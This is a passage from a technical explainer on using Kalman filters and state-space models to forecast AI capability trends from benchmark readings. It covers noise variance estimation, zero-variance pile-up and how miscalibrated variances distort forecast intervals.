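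One variance can be found without a search. If R is the same for every reading and the start is vague, the gains and innovations depend only on the noise ratio q, and F can be written as R × f, where f also depends only on q. For a given q, the best R is

R = (1/n) Σ e²/f

where n is the number of innovations in the sum. Substituting this value back leaves a likelihood that depends on q alone (and on the drift, if it is unknown), and the forecaster can plot it on a grid. The same shortcut works when the readings have different variances, provided that they are known up to a common multiplier. A forecaster could, for example, keep the relative sizes of Epoch AI's published errors and let the data determine their overall scale.

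### What separates Q from R

A change in capability persists and a measurement error doesn't. In the local level model, the change between successive monthly readings is

y(t) − y(t−1) = drift + w(t) + v(t) − v(t−1)

The difference between consecutive scores contains one process change and two measurement errors, so its variance is Q + 2R. The error v(t) appears in the next difference with the opposite sign, so a reading that is too high by chance makes one difference too large and the next too small. The covariance between neighbouring differences is therefore −R. R is this covariance with its sign reversed, and Q is the variance of the differences minus 2R.

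Koopman expresses this as a correlation of −1/(q + 2) between neighbouring changes. The correlation is −0.5 when all the scatter is measurement error and approaches zero as real movement accounts for more of it.

Irregular release dates also help separate process noise from measurement error. The change between two readings d months apart has variance d × Q + 2R, so it contains more process noise when the gap is longer. Two separate tests of the same model differ only by measurement error.

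Some engineering methods estimate the variances directly from such covariances. Moghe, Akella and Zanetti (2021) write in *Riemannian Trust-Region Based Adaptive Kalman Filter with Unknown Noise Covariance Matrices* that these methods need little computation or prior information but can produce invalid variances along the way. This happens with the four readings in the example. After subtracting the drift of 1.5, the changes are −3.5, +4.5 and −0.5. Their average square is 10.9 and the average product of neighbouring changes is −9.0, which gives R = 9 and Q = 10.9 − 18 = −7.1, an invalid result because a variance can't be negative. Moghe and colleagues avoid this by restricting their search to valid matrices, and maximum likelihood programs do the same by restricting Q to zero or above.

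### How little a short series can tell

The next table shows the four-reading example recalculated for several values of Q, with R = 4, the drift of 1.5 and the original start unchanged. The last column is the standard deviation of a 12-month forecast of capability.

| Q | Log-likelihood | 12-month standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.92 | 0.9 points |
| 0.25 | −8.96 | 2.0 points |
| 1 | −9.09 | 3.7 points |
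| 4 | −9.54 | 7.1 points |
| 20 | −10.84 | 15.6 points |

Maximum likelihood selects Q = 0. But the readings are only 1.2 times as probable under Q = 0 as under Q = 1, which would move someone from even odds to 54:46. The forecast interval is four times as wide under Q = 1. By the usual rule, a 95% confidence interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, and here it runs from 0 to about 20. (The rule is only approximate for so few readings, and for a variance that may be zero.)

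The evidence is weaker still when R is unknown. With a vague start and the best R for each noise ratio, the same four readings give:

| Noise ratio q | Best R | Implied Q | Log-likelihood below the maximum | 12-month standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 points |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.24 | 6.0 points |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 0.49 | 8.7 points |
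| Infinite | 0 | 10.9 | 0.75 | 11.4 points |

The first row describes perfectly steady progress with noisy benchmarks, and the last describes erratic progress with noise-free benchmarks. Both fit the data almost equally well. As R falls, Q rises to account for the same scatter, so the well-fitting pairs lie along a ridge.

More readings help, but slowly. For Q = 1 and R = 4, the variance of a one-month change is 9, compared with 8 if Q were zero. Over twelve months it is 20 compared with 8, a much clearer difference, but a two-year series contains only two separate twelve-month spans. Shephard gives a formula for the variance of the estimated noise ratio in a long series of T readings:

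2 × (q(q + 4))^1.5 / (T × (q + 2 − √(q(q + 4))))

At q = 0.25 this variance is 1.8/T, so the standard error is 0.13 with 100 readings and 0.27 with 25, which is more than q. METR's data cover 26 AIs, and a frontier series drawn from them has fewer readings. Shephard also found that the estimate's distribution looks Gaussian only when the sample is substantial, so these standard errors make the uncertainty look simpler than it is.

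### Estimates of exactly zero

In the first table, the likelihood was still rising as Q fell to zero. Putting the impossible value Q = −0.25 into the same formulas gives a log-likelihood of −8.88, higher than for any permitted value. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a set of software replication notes, attributes variance estimates of zero to cases where the likelihood peaks at a negative variance and the search stops at the boundary, zero.

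Statisticians call this the *pile-up problem* because, in repeated samples, a large share of the estimates are zero. Shephard describes an early simulation by Ansley and Newbold of a process equivalent to a local level model with q = 0.011. The estimated ratio was about 0.0001 or less in 3,278 of the 10,000 simulated series, each with 50 observations.

Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component*, showed that the treatment of the starting level matters a great deal. When the true Q is zero, maximum likelihood returns exactly zero 96% of the time if it also fits the starting level, and 66% of the time with a vague start. Zero is the right answer in that case. Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, extended the calculation to cases where it is wrong, using 5,000 simulated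 series for each. Their results depend on the number of readings times √q, so they can be converted into the probability of a false zero for series of different lengths:

| Monthly readings | q = 0.25, start fitted | q = 0.25, vague start | q = 0.01, start fitted | q = 0.01, vague start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 91% | 60% |
| 20 | 30% | 13% | 88% | 57% |
| 40 | 7% | 2% | 72% | 40% |

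The conversion is approximate because Stock and Watson simulated series of 500 observations and their model has no drift to estimate, but the vague start is clearly better. It accounts for the information used to estimate the start, much as dividing by n − 1 instead of n does for an ordinary sample variance. A forecaster can treat an unknown drift the same way, by making it a second hidden quantity with a vague start and no process noise.

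Buncic (2020), in *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate*, argues that pile-up is a problem only when one needs to distinguish a very small variance from zero. That is reasonable for a one-month forecast, but in long forecasts of AI capability a small variance may matter, especially the slope variance Q_s, because its effect grows with the cube of the lead time.

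### A correction from economics

Stock and Watson proposed an estimator that is as likely to be too high as too low. It starts from a test of whether the level has stayed constant. One such test keeps a running total of the deviations from the average, squares the totals, and combines them into a single number that is larger when the level has wandered. Simulations give the median of this number for each possible amount of wandering. The estimate is the amount whose median matches the number from the real data.

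For a series equivalent to ten readings with q = 0.25, this estimator returns a false zero 24% of the time, compared with 35% for maximum likelihood with a vague start. However, it can't make up for weak evidence in the data. For the four example readings with the drift removed, the test statistic is 0.11, which is below the lookup table's starting value of 0.118, so this estimate of Q is also zero.

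When Q is large, the correction needs more data than maximum likelihood to reach the same accuracy. At the equivalent of 40 readings with q = 0.25, the version Stock and Watson recommend needs 2.5 times as much. TomDoan, in *Stock and Watson JASA 1998 (Median Unbiased Estimator)*, adds that the published table, based on 5,000 simulations, contains considerable error, and provides a larger table.

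Stock and Watson studied whether the pace of economic growth had changed, which is similar to a question AI forecasters ask about AI progress. They treated quarterly growth in US output per person from 1947 to 1995 as a slowly moving trend plus noise. Maximum likelihood with a fitted start gave a constant trend of 1.80% a year. With a vague start, estimated trend growth fell slightly, from 1.91% in the 1950s to 1.68% in the early 1990s. The largest of the median-unbiased estimates implied a fall from 2.25% to 1.36%. None of the six tests rejected a constant trend at the 10% level, even with almost 200 quarters of data.

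The corresponding quantity in a local linear trend model is Q_s. An estimate of Q_s = 0 from a fit to two dozen AI models is very weak evidence about whether progress is speeding up.

The lookup table is valid only for the model that produced it. In a later version of the same paper, Buncic (2021) finds that a well-known estimate of the natural rate of interest came from applying the median-unbiased method to a misspecified model, from which the method can't recover the intended variance ratio. AI readings have uneven gaps and unequal values of R, so a forecaster would have to simulate a new table. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) offers a least-squares approach with a negligible risk of pile-up. Any method still has to choose among values that fit about equally well, which is harder than avoiding zero.

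### When the measurement error disappears instead

The estimate of R can also be zero. *State-space models' dirty little secrets* (Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in a model used to separate polar bears' own movement from the drift of the sea ice under them. For three of 15 bears, the model estimated almost no error in the ice data, though those bears had walked on much the same ice as the others. The estimated distances for these three were at the high end of the range because the model had counted measurement error as walking.

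To see how often this happens, the researchers simulated 1,400 series of 100 observations each. The standard deviation of the measurement error was always 0.1, and that of the process noise ranged from 0.01 to 1. The hidden quantity tended to return to its average, keeping 70% of its value from one step to the next, and the researchers estimated this persistence along with both variances. In 29.6% of the series, the errors in the estimated hidden quantity were at least 50% larger than with the true settings. These failures were concentrated in series where measurement error exceeded process noise, which is also where a filter can help most.

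That failure rate is probably too high for AI capability, because a local level model fixes the persistence at 100%, and Auger-Méthé and colleagues found fewer problems when they simulated one. Some estimates were still zero when the standard deviation of the measurement error was ten times that of the process noise (q = 0.01). Extending the original series to 500 observations didn't fully solve the problem either, and AI forecasters have far fewer readings than that.

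The study's most useful result is that outside information about the measurement error can reduce bad fits. When the researchers fixed this error at its true value, the share of bad fits fell from 29.6% to 5.0%.

### Fixing R, and what happens if it is too low

AI forecasters are better placed than many ecologists to fix R, because evaluators publish error estimates. Fixing R removes the ridge in the likelihood and leaves Q, and perhaps the drift, to be estimated. *Ordinal Outcome State-Space Models for Intensive Longitudinal Data* reports that the measurement model and the dynamics were difficult to estimate together from real questionnaire data, and proposes a related approach that estimates them in two steps. Running a filter on published ECI values is already a two-step approach, because Epoch AI fits the benchmarks first.

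The drawback is that any error in R also causes an error in the estimate of Q. If R is too small, a larger Q raises the likelihood by accounting for the scatter in the readings that R leaves unexplained. The next table shows the values that the estimates would approach in a very long series whose true variances are Q = 1 and R = 4.

| R fixed at | Fitted Q | Settled gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 0.86 |
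| 2 | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| 4 (correct) | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

Setting R at a quarter of its true value makes the fitted Q more than five times too large, so the filter counts measurement errors as progress. The larger Q doesn't fully compensate for the low R, because process noise can't reproduce the tendency of measurement errors to reverse. As a result, neighbouring innovations in the first row have a correlation of −0.36, whereas correct variances would leave them uncorrelated.

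This mistake is easy to make with benchmark data. For the ARC-AGI-like benchmark discussed earlier, a forecaster who counted only question sampling would set R about seven times lower than Epoch AI's broader noise term implies. Setting R too high distorts the estimate of Q less in this example. METR's published intervals probably overstate R, and it makes sense to fit Q at both ends of the plausible range of R (0.08 to 0.29 for Claude Opus 4.5) and see whether the forecast changes much.

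Measuring R better may help more than extending the series. Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite work by Dennis and others showing that repeated counts in the same survey make the two variances much easier to separate, sometimes more so than extra years of surveys. For AI, this would mean testing the same models again with different questions and scaffolds.

### Profiles, priors and averages

A *profile likelihood* shows how tightly the data constrain Q. For each value of Q, the forecaster maximizes the likelihood over the other parameters and plots the resulting log-likelihood. The second table of likelihoods above is a profile over the noise ratio. A flat curve, or one that peaks at zero, is a warning against relying on the single best estimate. For a similar check by simulation, the forecaster generates a few hundred artificial series with the real dates and a plausible Q, refits the model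 to each, and counts how often the estimate of Q is zero. If the fitted Q is zero, the simulation needs a positive value instead, because series generated with no process noise can't show how often the fit misses it.

Both checks are easy to run, but neither produces a forecast. To make one, the forecaster needs a way to choose among the remaining values of Q. The most direct is a *prior*, a probability distribution for Q based on information from outside the series. Q is a monthly variance, which is easier to judge when converted to a yearly figure. With Q = 1, a typical year's progress differs from the drift by √12, or about 3.5 points. A forecaster who finds that believable for a trend of 18 points a year, but would be surprised by a difference of 10, can choose a prior that puts most of its weight below Q = 8.

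A prior can keep the estimate away from zero, but in a short series it also largely determines the estimate. This is true even of very broad priors, which are meant to be neutral. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues repeated their simulations with such priors, the estimates no longer piled up at zero, but many were still far from the truth, and the bad fits were harder to recognise. Software defaults also need checking. If the user gives no prior for the process noise, TensorFlow's *tfp.sts.LocalLevel* constructs one from the series itself by a rule of thumb, so the prior adds no outside knowledge about AI progress.

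A forecaster who has a prior over Q can run the filter for several values instead of picking one, then average the forecasts, weighting each by its Q's prior probability times its likelihood. If the prior gives equal weight to Q = 0, 0.25, 1 and 4 in the four-reading example, with R fixed at 4, the likelihoods change the weights from 25% each to 30%, 29%, 25% and 16%. The variance of the averaged forecast is the weighted average of the four variances, plus a small amount because the four central forecasts differ. Twelve months ahead, the standard deviation is 3.6 points.

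The averaged distribution is non-Gaussian, with a narrow peak from the small values of Q and long tails from the large ones. Its 95% interval is about ±8 points, compared with ±7.1 for a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, and the difference is greater for more extreme outcomes. Maximum likelihood, with Q = 0, would have given an interval of ±1.8 points.

The tails of the forecast depend heavily on the largest value of Q in the prior. Adding Q = 16 to the list, again with equal prior weights, gives that value a final weight of only 5%, but raises the standard deviation of the forecast from 3.6 to 4.8 points. Four readings are too few to tell whether 16 belongs on the list. A forecaster who publishes an averaged interval should therefore also publish the prior and the interval that a reasonable alternative prior would have produced.

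## How wrong noise variances distort the trend and the forecast

A forecaster who estimates Q from a short series will probably get it wrong, and R may be wrong too. *Miscalibrated variances* are values of Q or R that differ from the true ones. They make the filter give new readings too much or too little weight, so its estimate of latent capability is less accurate. They also make it calculate the wrong margin of error. In a forecast a year ahead, the wrong margin usually matters far more than the lost accuracy.

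### True error and reported error

Take the local level model with a known drift and monthly readings, and suppose that the gain has settled at K. Each month capability departs from its drift by w, and the reading contains an error v. The update removes a share K of the gap between the prediction and the truth, but it also adds a share K of the measurement error:

new error = (1 − K) × (old error + w) − K × v

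The old error, w and v are independent, so their variances add. If V is the variance at which the error settles, then V = (1 − K)²(V + Q) + K²R. Solving for V gives

V = [(1 − K)²Q + K²R] / [K(2 − K)]

Q and R in this formula are the true values. The formula holds for any fixed gain between 0 and 1, including one that someone picked by eye for exponential smoothing.

The filter can't calculate V because it has only the assumed values of Q and R. The variance it does calculate settles at K times the assumed R. The table compares V with this variance for a true Q of 1 and a true R of 4, the same invented values as before. In each row after the first, one assumed value is wrong and the other is correct.

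| Assumed value | Gain | True error (standard deviation) | Reported error (standard deviation) | Share of true error variance due to measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.39 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 62% |
| Q = 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.17 | 0.62 | 4% |
| Q = 25 | 0.88 | 1.77 | 1.87 | 99.5% |
| R = 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.54 | 0.60 | 97% |
| R = 32 | 0.16 | 1.65 | 2.28 | 13% |

When Q is far too low, the filter treats real changes as measurement error and takes many months to absorb them. Its estimate is smooth but lags the true trend. The reported error is less than a third of the true error, so a 95% interval for current capability contains the true value only 42% of the time.

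When Q is far too high, the estimate follows every reading. Its true error is 1.77 points, only slightly smaller than the 2 points of a single reading, so the earlier data barely improve it. The reported error is still about right. Setting R too low also makes the estimate follow the readings too closely, but the reported error is much too small because R understates the noise in each reading. The 95% interval then contains the true value only 56% of the time.

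The lag is easier to see on a single path. Kurt and Orguner (2025), in *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies*, consider target-tracking tests in which the target always follows the same predetermined route and only the measurement errors vary. The filter's average squared error is then the variance due to measurement errors plus the square of a bias, and the variance that the filter calculates no longer describes it. AI progress has also followed only one path. If capability gains D points a month more than the assumed drift, the estimate settles at a distance of

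lag = D × (1 − K) / K

below the truth. Suppose the assumed drift is 1.5 points a month and the true pace is 2. With the correct gain of 0.39 the estimate is 0.8 points too low, and with a gain of 0.10 it is 4.8 points too low. More data at the same pace won't close the gap.

A higher gain shortens the lag but lets more measurement error into the estimate. The same trade-off occurs in *disturbance observers*, filters that estimate an unseen force acting on a machine. According to *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers* (2024), a larger process variance removes the bias faster but leaves a larger error once the filter has settled.

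### The same mistakes a year ahead

For a forecast 12 months ahead, the true error variance is V + 12Q. The filter computes it as its own variance plus 12 times the *assumed* Q.

| Assumed value | True error after 12 months | Reported error after 12 months | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 3.7 | 3.7 | 95% |
| Q = 0.04 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 34% |
| Q = 25 | 3.9 | 17.4 | nearly 100% |
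| R = 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 93% |
| R = 32 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 97% |

The central forecasts are almost equally accurate in every row. Assuming a Q 25 times too low increases the true error by 11%, and assuming one 25 times too high increases it by 6%. The intervals, however, are about 4.4 times too narrow when Q is too low and 4.5 times too wide when it is too high. Even when Q is only four times too low, the 95% interval contains just 70% of outcomes.

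An eightfold error in R has little effect this far ahead because most of the variance comes from future changes. It does more harm in the short term. A 95% interval for next month's published reading contains only 68% of results when the assumed R is 0.5, compared with 81% when the assumed Q is 0.04.

The range for a forecast date can also be too narrow. In the earlier example, capability was at 157.26 and rising by 1.5 points a month towards a threshold of 170. With Q set to 0.04, the filter gives an 80% range of 7.8 to 9.2 months for the crossing, but the range based on its true errors is 5.7 to 12 months. The problem is more visible in time-horizon forecasts once they are converted to hours. An interval of one doubling either way means a factor of 2, but if the interval should be 4.4 times as wide, the factor should be 21.

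Because the settled gain depends only on the noise ratio, multiplying Q and R by the same number changes the width of the forecast interval but not the forecast itself. *Discrete-time Kalman filter under incorrect noise covariances* (Saab, 1995) describes a special case in which gains are insensitive to such scaling. If both assumed variances are a quarter of their true values, every interval is half as wide as it should be, and a 95% interval contains about 67% of outcomes. In a short series, the early gains stay the same only if the starting variance is also scaled or is vague.

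### When a wrong R leads to a wrong Q

The table above assumes that the forecaster gets one variance wrong and the other exactly right. In practice, someone who fixes R and then fits Q by likelihood will pass the mistake on. The previous section gave the values of Q that a very long series would produce for several fixed values of R. Putting those pairs into the formula for V gives:

| R fixed at | Fitted Q | True error now | Reported error now | True error after 12 months | Reported error after 12 months |
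|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 4 (correct) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

In the first row, the filter's uncertainty range is too narrow for today and far too wide for next year. The low R has raised Q, so its effect is no longer mainly on near forecasts.

The fault would be hard to notice from short forecasts, because maximum likelihood chooses Q so that the predicted one-month errors match the actual ones. Even in the first row, about 94% of next month's readings fall inside the 95% interval. The fault would still be detectable from the correlation between innovations. *Analysis, Detection and Correction of Misspecified Discrete Time State Space Models* (El Kolei and Patras, 2018) uses such correlations to detect wrong parameters in general.

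Fixing R at twice its true value does much less damage than fixing it too low. A forecaster who is unsure about R should therefore choose a value near the high end of the plausible range, at least when fitting Q afterwards.

### Choosing the gain and the width separately

A forecaster can use one value of Q to set the gain and another to calculate the interval. The next table gives the true standard deviation of a 12-month forecast, with R = 4 throughout. The rows show the Q used to set the gain, and the columns show the true Q.

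| Q used for the gain | True Q = 0.25 | True Q = 1 | True Q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The error changes by at most 12% down a column but more than triples along a row. A moderate Q is therefore good enough for setting the gain, but choosing the width of the interval is harder. A forecaster who can't rule out Q = 4 could set the gain with Q = 1 and publish one interval for Q = 1 and another for Q = 4.

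The choice of gain matters more when estimating current capability or when the slope can change. In the examples above, a poor choice can raise the error in the estimate of current capability by 40% to 75%.

### Noise and lag in the slope

Consider two filters for the local linear trend model, one with a level gain of 0.4 and a slope gain of 0.1, and a more sluggish one with gains of 0.2 and 0.022. With monthly readings, the settled gains reveal the assumed slope variance:

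Q_s / R = (slope gain)² / (1 − level gain)

With R = 4, the responsive filter corresponds to Q_s = 0.067 and the sluggish one to Q_s = 0.0024. Over a year, the slope would typically change by 0.9 points a month with the first value and by 0.17 with the second. Both filters allow for almost no random change in the level itself.

Measurement error affects a 12-month forecast mainly through the estimated slope. It contributes a standard deviation of 2.0√R for the responsive filter and 0.8√R for the sluggish one, or 4.0 and 1.6 points when R is 4. If progress is steady, the sluggish filter is clearly better.

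Suppose the true slope increases once, by D points a month, and then stays constant. The table shows how far each filter's 12-month forecast falls below the true value, ignoring measurement error.

| Monthly readings since the change | Gains 0.4 and 0.1 | Gains 0.2 and 0.022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4D | 12.5D |
| 4 | 6.1D | 12.1D |
| 8 | 0.8D | 9.1D |
| 12 | −0.5D | 5.6D |

On the day of the change, the sluggish filter's forecast is too low by 12D, and four months later the error is just as large. The filter has corrected part of its slope estimate by then, but its level estimate has fallen behind. The responsive filter has halved its error after four months, and after a year it slightly overshoots.

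Which filter forecasts better depends on the size of D. Counting only measurement error and this one change, and again with R = 4, the two filters have the same average squared error after four readings if D is about 0.35 points a month, roughly a quarter of a trend of 1.5. At that point, the sluggish filter forecasts better if the change is smaller, and the responsive filter does if it is larger.

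A wrong Q_s also makes the forecast interval wrong, and the error grows the further ahead the forecast is. The next table uses the earlier values Q = 1 and R = 4, with a true Q_s of 0.01. Each cell gives the true standard deviation followed by the reported one.

| Assumed Q_s | Reading, 1 month ahead | Capability, 12 months ahead | Capability, 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.8 / 2.6 | 7.3 / 4.5 | 13.9 / 7.2 |
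| 0.01 (correct) | 2.7 / 2.7 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 12.0 / 12.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 7.4 / 12.0 | 14.1 / 27.5 |

The assumed Q_s rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. The reported error of next month's reading changes by only about 12%, which is why these values are so hard to tell apart by likelihood, but the two-year interval becomes almost four times as wide. A forecaster could therefore predict monthly readings well for a long time and still publish two-year intervals that are badly wrong.

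### The theory of filters with incorrect variances

Engineers worked out the general version of these calculations in the 1960s. Heffes (1966), in *The effect of erroneous models on the Kalman filter response*, derived a recursion for the actual error of a filter whose starting variance, process variance or measurement variance is wrong. For the local level model, with a gap of d months between readings, it is

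true P = true M + d × Q

new true M = (1 − K)² × true P + K² × R

The gain K is calculated from the noise variances the filter assumes, while Q and R are the true variances. The formula for V follows from setting d = 1 and letting the variance reach a steady state. Heffes's equation also covers gains set by a simple rule instead of the full calculation.

Nishimura (1970), in *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses such recursions to put bounds on the true error. If the assumed Q, the assumed R and the assumed starting variance are all at least as large as the true ones, the reported variance is never smaller than the true variance. If all three are too small or exactly right, the reported variance is never larger than the true one. *Recursive performance ranking of kalman filter with mismatched noise covariances* (2019) adds the error of a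 correctly set filter to the comparison. The order at every time step is:

- variances too large: reported ≥ true ≥ best possible
- variances too small: true ≥ best possible ≥ reported

The proof does not cover mixed mistakes, such as setting R too low and Q too high, because these can push the reported error in either direction. In the row with R fixed at 1, the reported error was too small for today's estimate and too large for next year's forecast.

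These bounds justify inflating the assumed variances on purpose, which Moghe and colleagues note engineers have often done. Doubling both Q and R, for example, leaves the settled gain unchanged and makes each interval 41% wider. The reported error will then be at least as large as the true one, provided that neither true variance is more than twice the forecaster's best guess and the starting variance is also large enough.

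Nishimura considers optimistic settings especially dangerous, but warns that excessive caution also does harm. In one example, a spacecraft travels at constant speed while a station measures its distance. Setting the initial variance of its speed to either half or ten times the true value made the position errors overshoot early on. Errors in the initial variance of its position mattered less. Speed corresponds to the slope in a local linear trend filter and position to the level, so the slope's starting variance needs more care than the level's.

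### Why Q = 0 is a special case

Lyu, Wen and colleagues (2024) review the later theory in *Performance Analysis of Distributed Filtering under Mismatched Noise Covariances*. Fitzgerald showed that a filter's true errors can grow without limit, and Sangsuk-Iam and Bullock analysed when a discrete-time filter's errors converge or diverge. Lyu and colleagues extend the theory to networks of sensors and prove that the reported and true error variances both settle at fixed values under conditions stated in terms of the assumed variances.

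One of these conditions matters a great deal for AI forecasts, namely that the filter must allow for random changes in latent capability, because those changes never fade. In the local level model, any positive Q meets this condition, however wrong its value, but Q = 0 does not. Maximum likelihood often estimates Q as exactly zero when the series is short.

With Q = 0, a known drift and a vague start, the gain after n monthly readings is 1/n. The reported variance is R/n, but the recursion gives a true variance of

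R/n + Q(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n)

The first term shrinks as data accumulate and the second grows. With a true Q of 1 and R of 4, the filter's reported standard deviation after 24 readings is 0.41 points, while the true one is 2.8. After 60 readings, the reported value is 0.26 and the true value is 4.4. Engineers call it *divergence* when a filter's reported uncertainty falls while its actual error grows.

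Fitting a straight line with an unknown slope has a similar weakness. Suppose a line is fitted by least squares to 24 monthly readings from the same process and extended for 12 months. The scatter around the line includes some of the random changes in capability, so the estimated measurement variance averages 5.7 instead of 4. The usual formula then gives the trend line a standard deviation of about 1.7 points at the end of the 12 months. The true forecast error has a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so the textbook 95% interval for the trend contains actual capability only about half the time. Published confidence bands around a trend line can be too narrow for the same reason when they treat departures from the line as independent errors.

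All these results assume that the model is right apart from its variances. If it isn't, even the true variances may not give the best estimates. Greenberg and colleagues simulated radar tracking with targets that turn and accelerate, which the filter's straight-line motion model doesn't allow for. The Q and R that minimized the position errors gave more accurate positions than the true noise variances did. One reason is that errors in a radar's distance measurements become dependent over time when the measurements are converted to map coordinates. The errors in METR's readings aren't independent either.

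Greenberg and colleagues' search for Q and R requires training data with known true positions. People forecasting AI capability never learn its true value, but they could choose Q and R to minimise errors in predicting later readings. As Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge, the chosen values then lose their separate meaning as noise variances, so the forecaster would have to set the width of the forecast interval another way.

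### Trends in asset prices and interest rates

Finance offers a harder version of the problem. Bel Hadj Ayed, Loeper and Abergel (2015), in *Forecasting Trends with Asset Prices*, treat the expected return on an asset as a hidden trend and its daily returns as noisy readings. Two parameters describe the trend: σ, the strength of the random shocks to it, and λ, the rate at which it returns to zero. The volatility of the price, S, acts as measurement noise. If the investor's filter uses σ and λ when the true values are σ* and λ*, the variance of its error settles at

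(S² / 2β) × [λ(β − 1)² + λ*(β*² − 1)(λ*β + λ) / (λβ + λ*)]

where β = √(1 + σ²/(λ²S²)), and β* is the same expression with the true values. The first term in the square brackets is price noise that the filter mistakes for trend. The second is movement in the trend that the filter misses.

Bel Hadj Ayed and colleagues work through two opposite mistakes at a price volatility of 30%. They give the errors as standard deviations of the estimated annual return.

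| True trend | Investor's assumption | Error with correct parameters | Error with wrong parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and short-lived (σ* = 10%, λ* = 5) | Strong and lasting (σ = 90%, λ = 1) | 3.16% | over 25% |
| Strong and lasting (σ* = 90%, λ* = 1) | Weak and short-lived (σ = 10%, λ = 5) | 44% | over 60% |

In the first row, the filter follows price noise too closely, and that noise accounts for about 99% of its error variance. In the second, it hardly reacts to the data. The trend has a standard deviation of about 63%, so an investor who ignored the data and always guessed zero would do about as well.

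Wrong parameters affected the estimated direction of the trend less than its estimated size. Even then, when the estimate is positive, the true trend is more likely than not to be positive. For an estimate one standard deviation above zero, that probability changed little as the parameters varied. Similarly, a badly tuned filter may still show correctly that AI progress is faster than usual but estimate poorly how much faster. This is only an analogy, since the result depends on a trend that keeps returning to a known average.

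Two other differences limit the comparison. First, AI capability has risen by far more than the error in a typical reading, so its general upward trend is much easier to see than an asset's expected return. Second, the asset's trend returns to zero, so the error of a filter that adapts slowly can't greatly exceed the trend's own spread. Latent capability in a local level model doesn't return to a fixed value, so adapting too slowly can cause larger errors in AI forecasts.

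The difficulty of choosing the parameters does carry over. Even for a strong and lasting trend, an investor would need about 30 years of daily prices to estimate the parameter λ with a standard deviation of half its true value, and 742 years to reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of the true value.

In economics, a mistake in one variance made a trend look steeper than the data justified. The misspecified model of the natural rate of interest mentioned earlier, by Holston, Laubach and Williams, includes a hidden factor that has been falling. According to *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate*, the misspecification made the noise ratio for this factor much too large, and correcting it gives a gentler decline. Central banks and asset managers use the model's estimates as a reference, according to *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate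 of Interest* (2021).

### Short and irregular series

The formula for V assumes that the filter has settled, but a frontier series of 15 or 20 readings may be too short for that. Heffes's recursion also works before the filter settles, for any sequence of gaps and for readings with different measurement variances. Nishimura's bounds hold from the first reading onwards. The next table applies the recursion to the earlier example, which started with a variance of 4, with the assumed Q again set to 0.04 instead of 1.

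| Monthly readings | True error now | Reported error now | How many times too narrow the 12-month interval is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 1.84 | 0.67 | 4.1 |
| Settled | 2.17 | 0.62 | 4.4 |

If Q is too low, the estimate gets worse gradually, because the gain starts high and the lag takes time to build up. After four readings, the estimate is only about 10% less accurate than a correctly set filter's. The year-ahead interval is by then already more than three times too narrow, because most of its width comes from the assumed Q and hardly depends on the length of the series. If Q is far too high, the error in the current estimate is close to its long-run level after a single reading.

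Gaps between releases worsen the effect of a low Q. During three months without a reading, the true error variance grows by 3, while the filter adds only 0.12 to its reported variance. For the settled filter, this increases the ratio of true to reported error from 3.5 to 3.9.

When measurement errors differ between readings, using the wrong R for a noisy reading can also make the estimate less accurate. The true error variance after an update is (1 − K)²P + K²R, where P is the variance before the update. This equals P when the gain K is zero and again when K is twice its correct value, so with any larger gain, the update does more harm than ignoring the reading. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies an R of 0.86, compared with 0.27 for GPT-5. Suppose a forecaster uses 0.27 for both, and the prediction for Opus 4.6 has a variance of 0.3 (an invented value). The gain is then 0.53 instead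 of the correct 0.26. The true standard deviation of the error rises slightly, from 0.548 to 0.553 doublings, while the filter's reported value falls to 0.38. The correct R would have reduced the true value to 0.47.

A forecaster can do all of these calculations without the scores, using the release dates and the measurement variances. Running the recursion for several possible true values of Q shows how far the reported error could be from the true error.

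## When progress changes pace or errors are not Gaussian

Every filter so far has used one pair of variances, Q and R, for the whole series. This assumes that large surprises are very rare and equally likely in any month. AI progress probably violates that assumption, because its pace rose in 2024 and may have risen again since late 2025, and some benchmark errors are far larger than a Gaussian distribution would predict. Even the best fixed values of Q and R handle these changes and errors badly.

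### Evidence that the pace has changed

In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, the machine-learning coding test. To test how well each curve predicted, Epoch fitted it to the readings up to some date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more reading to the fit and repeated the process.

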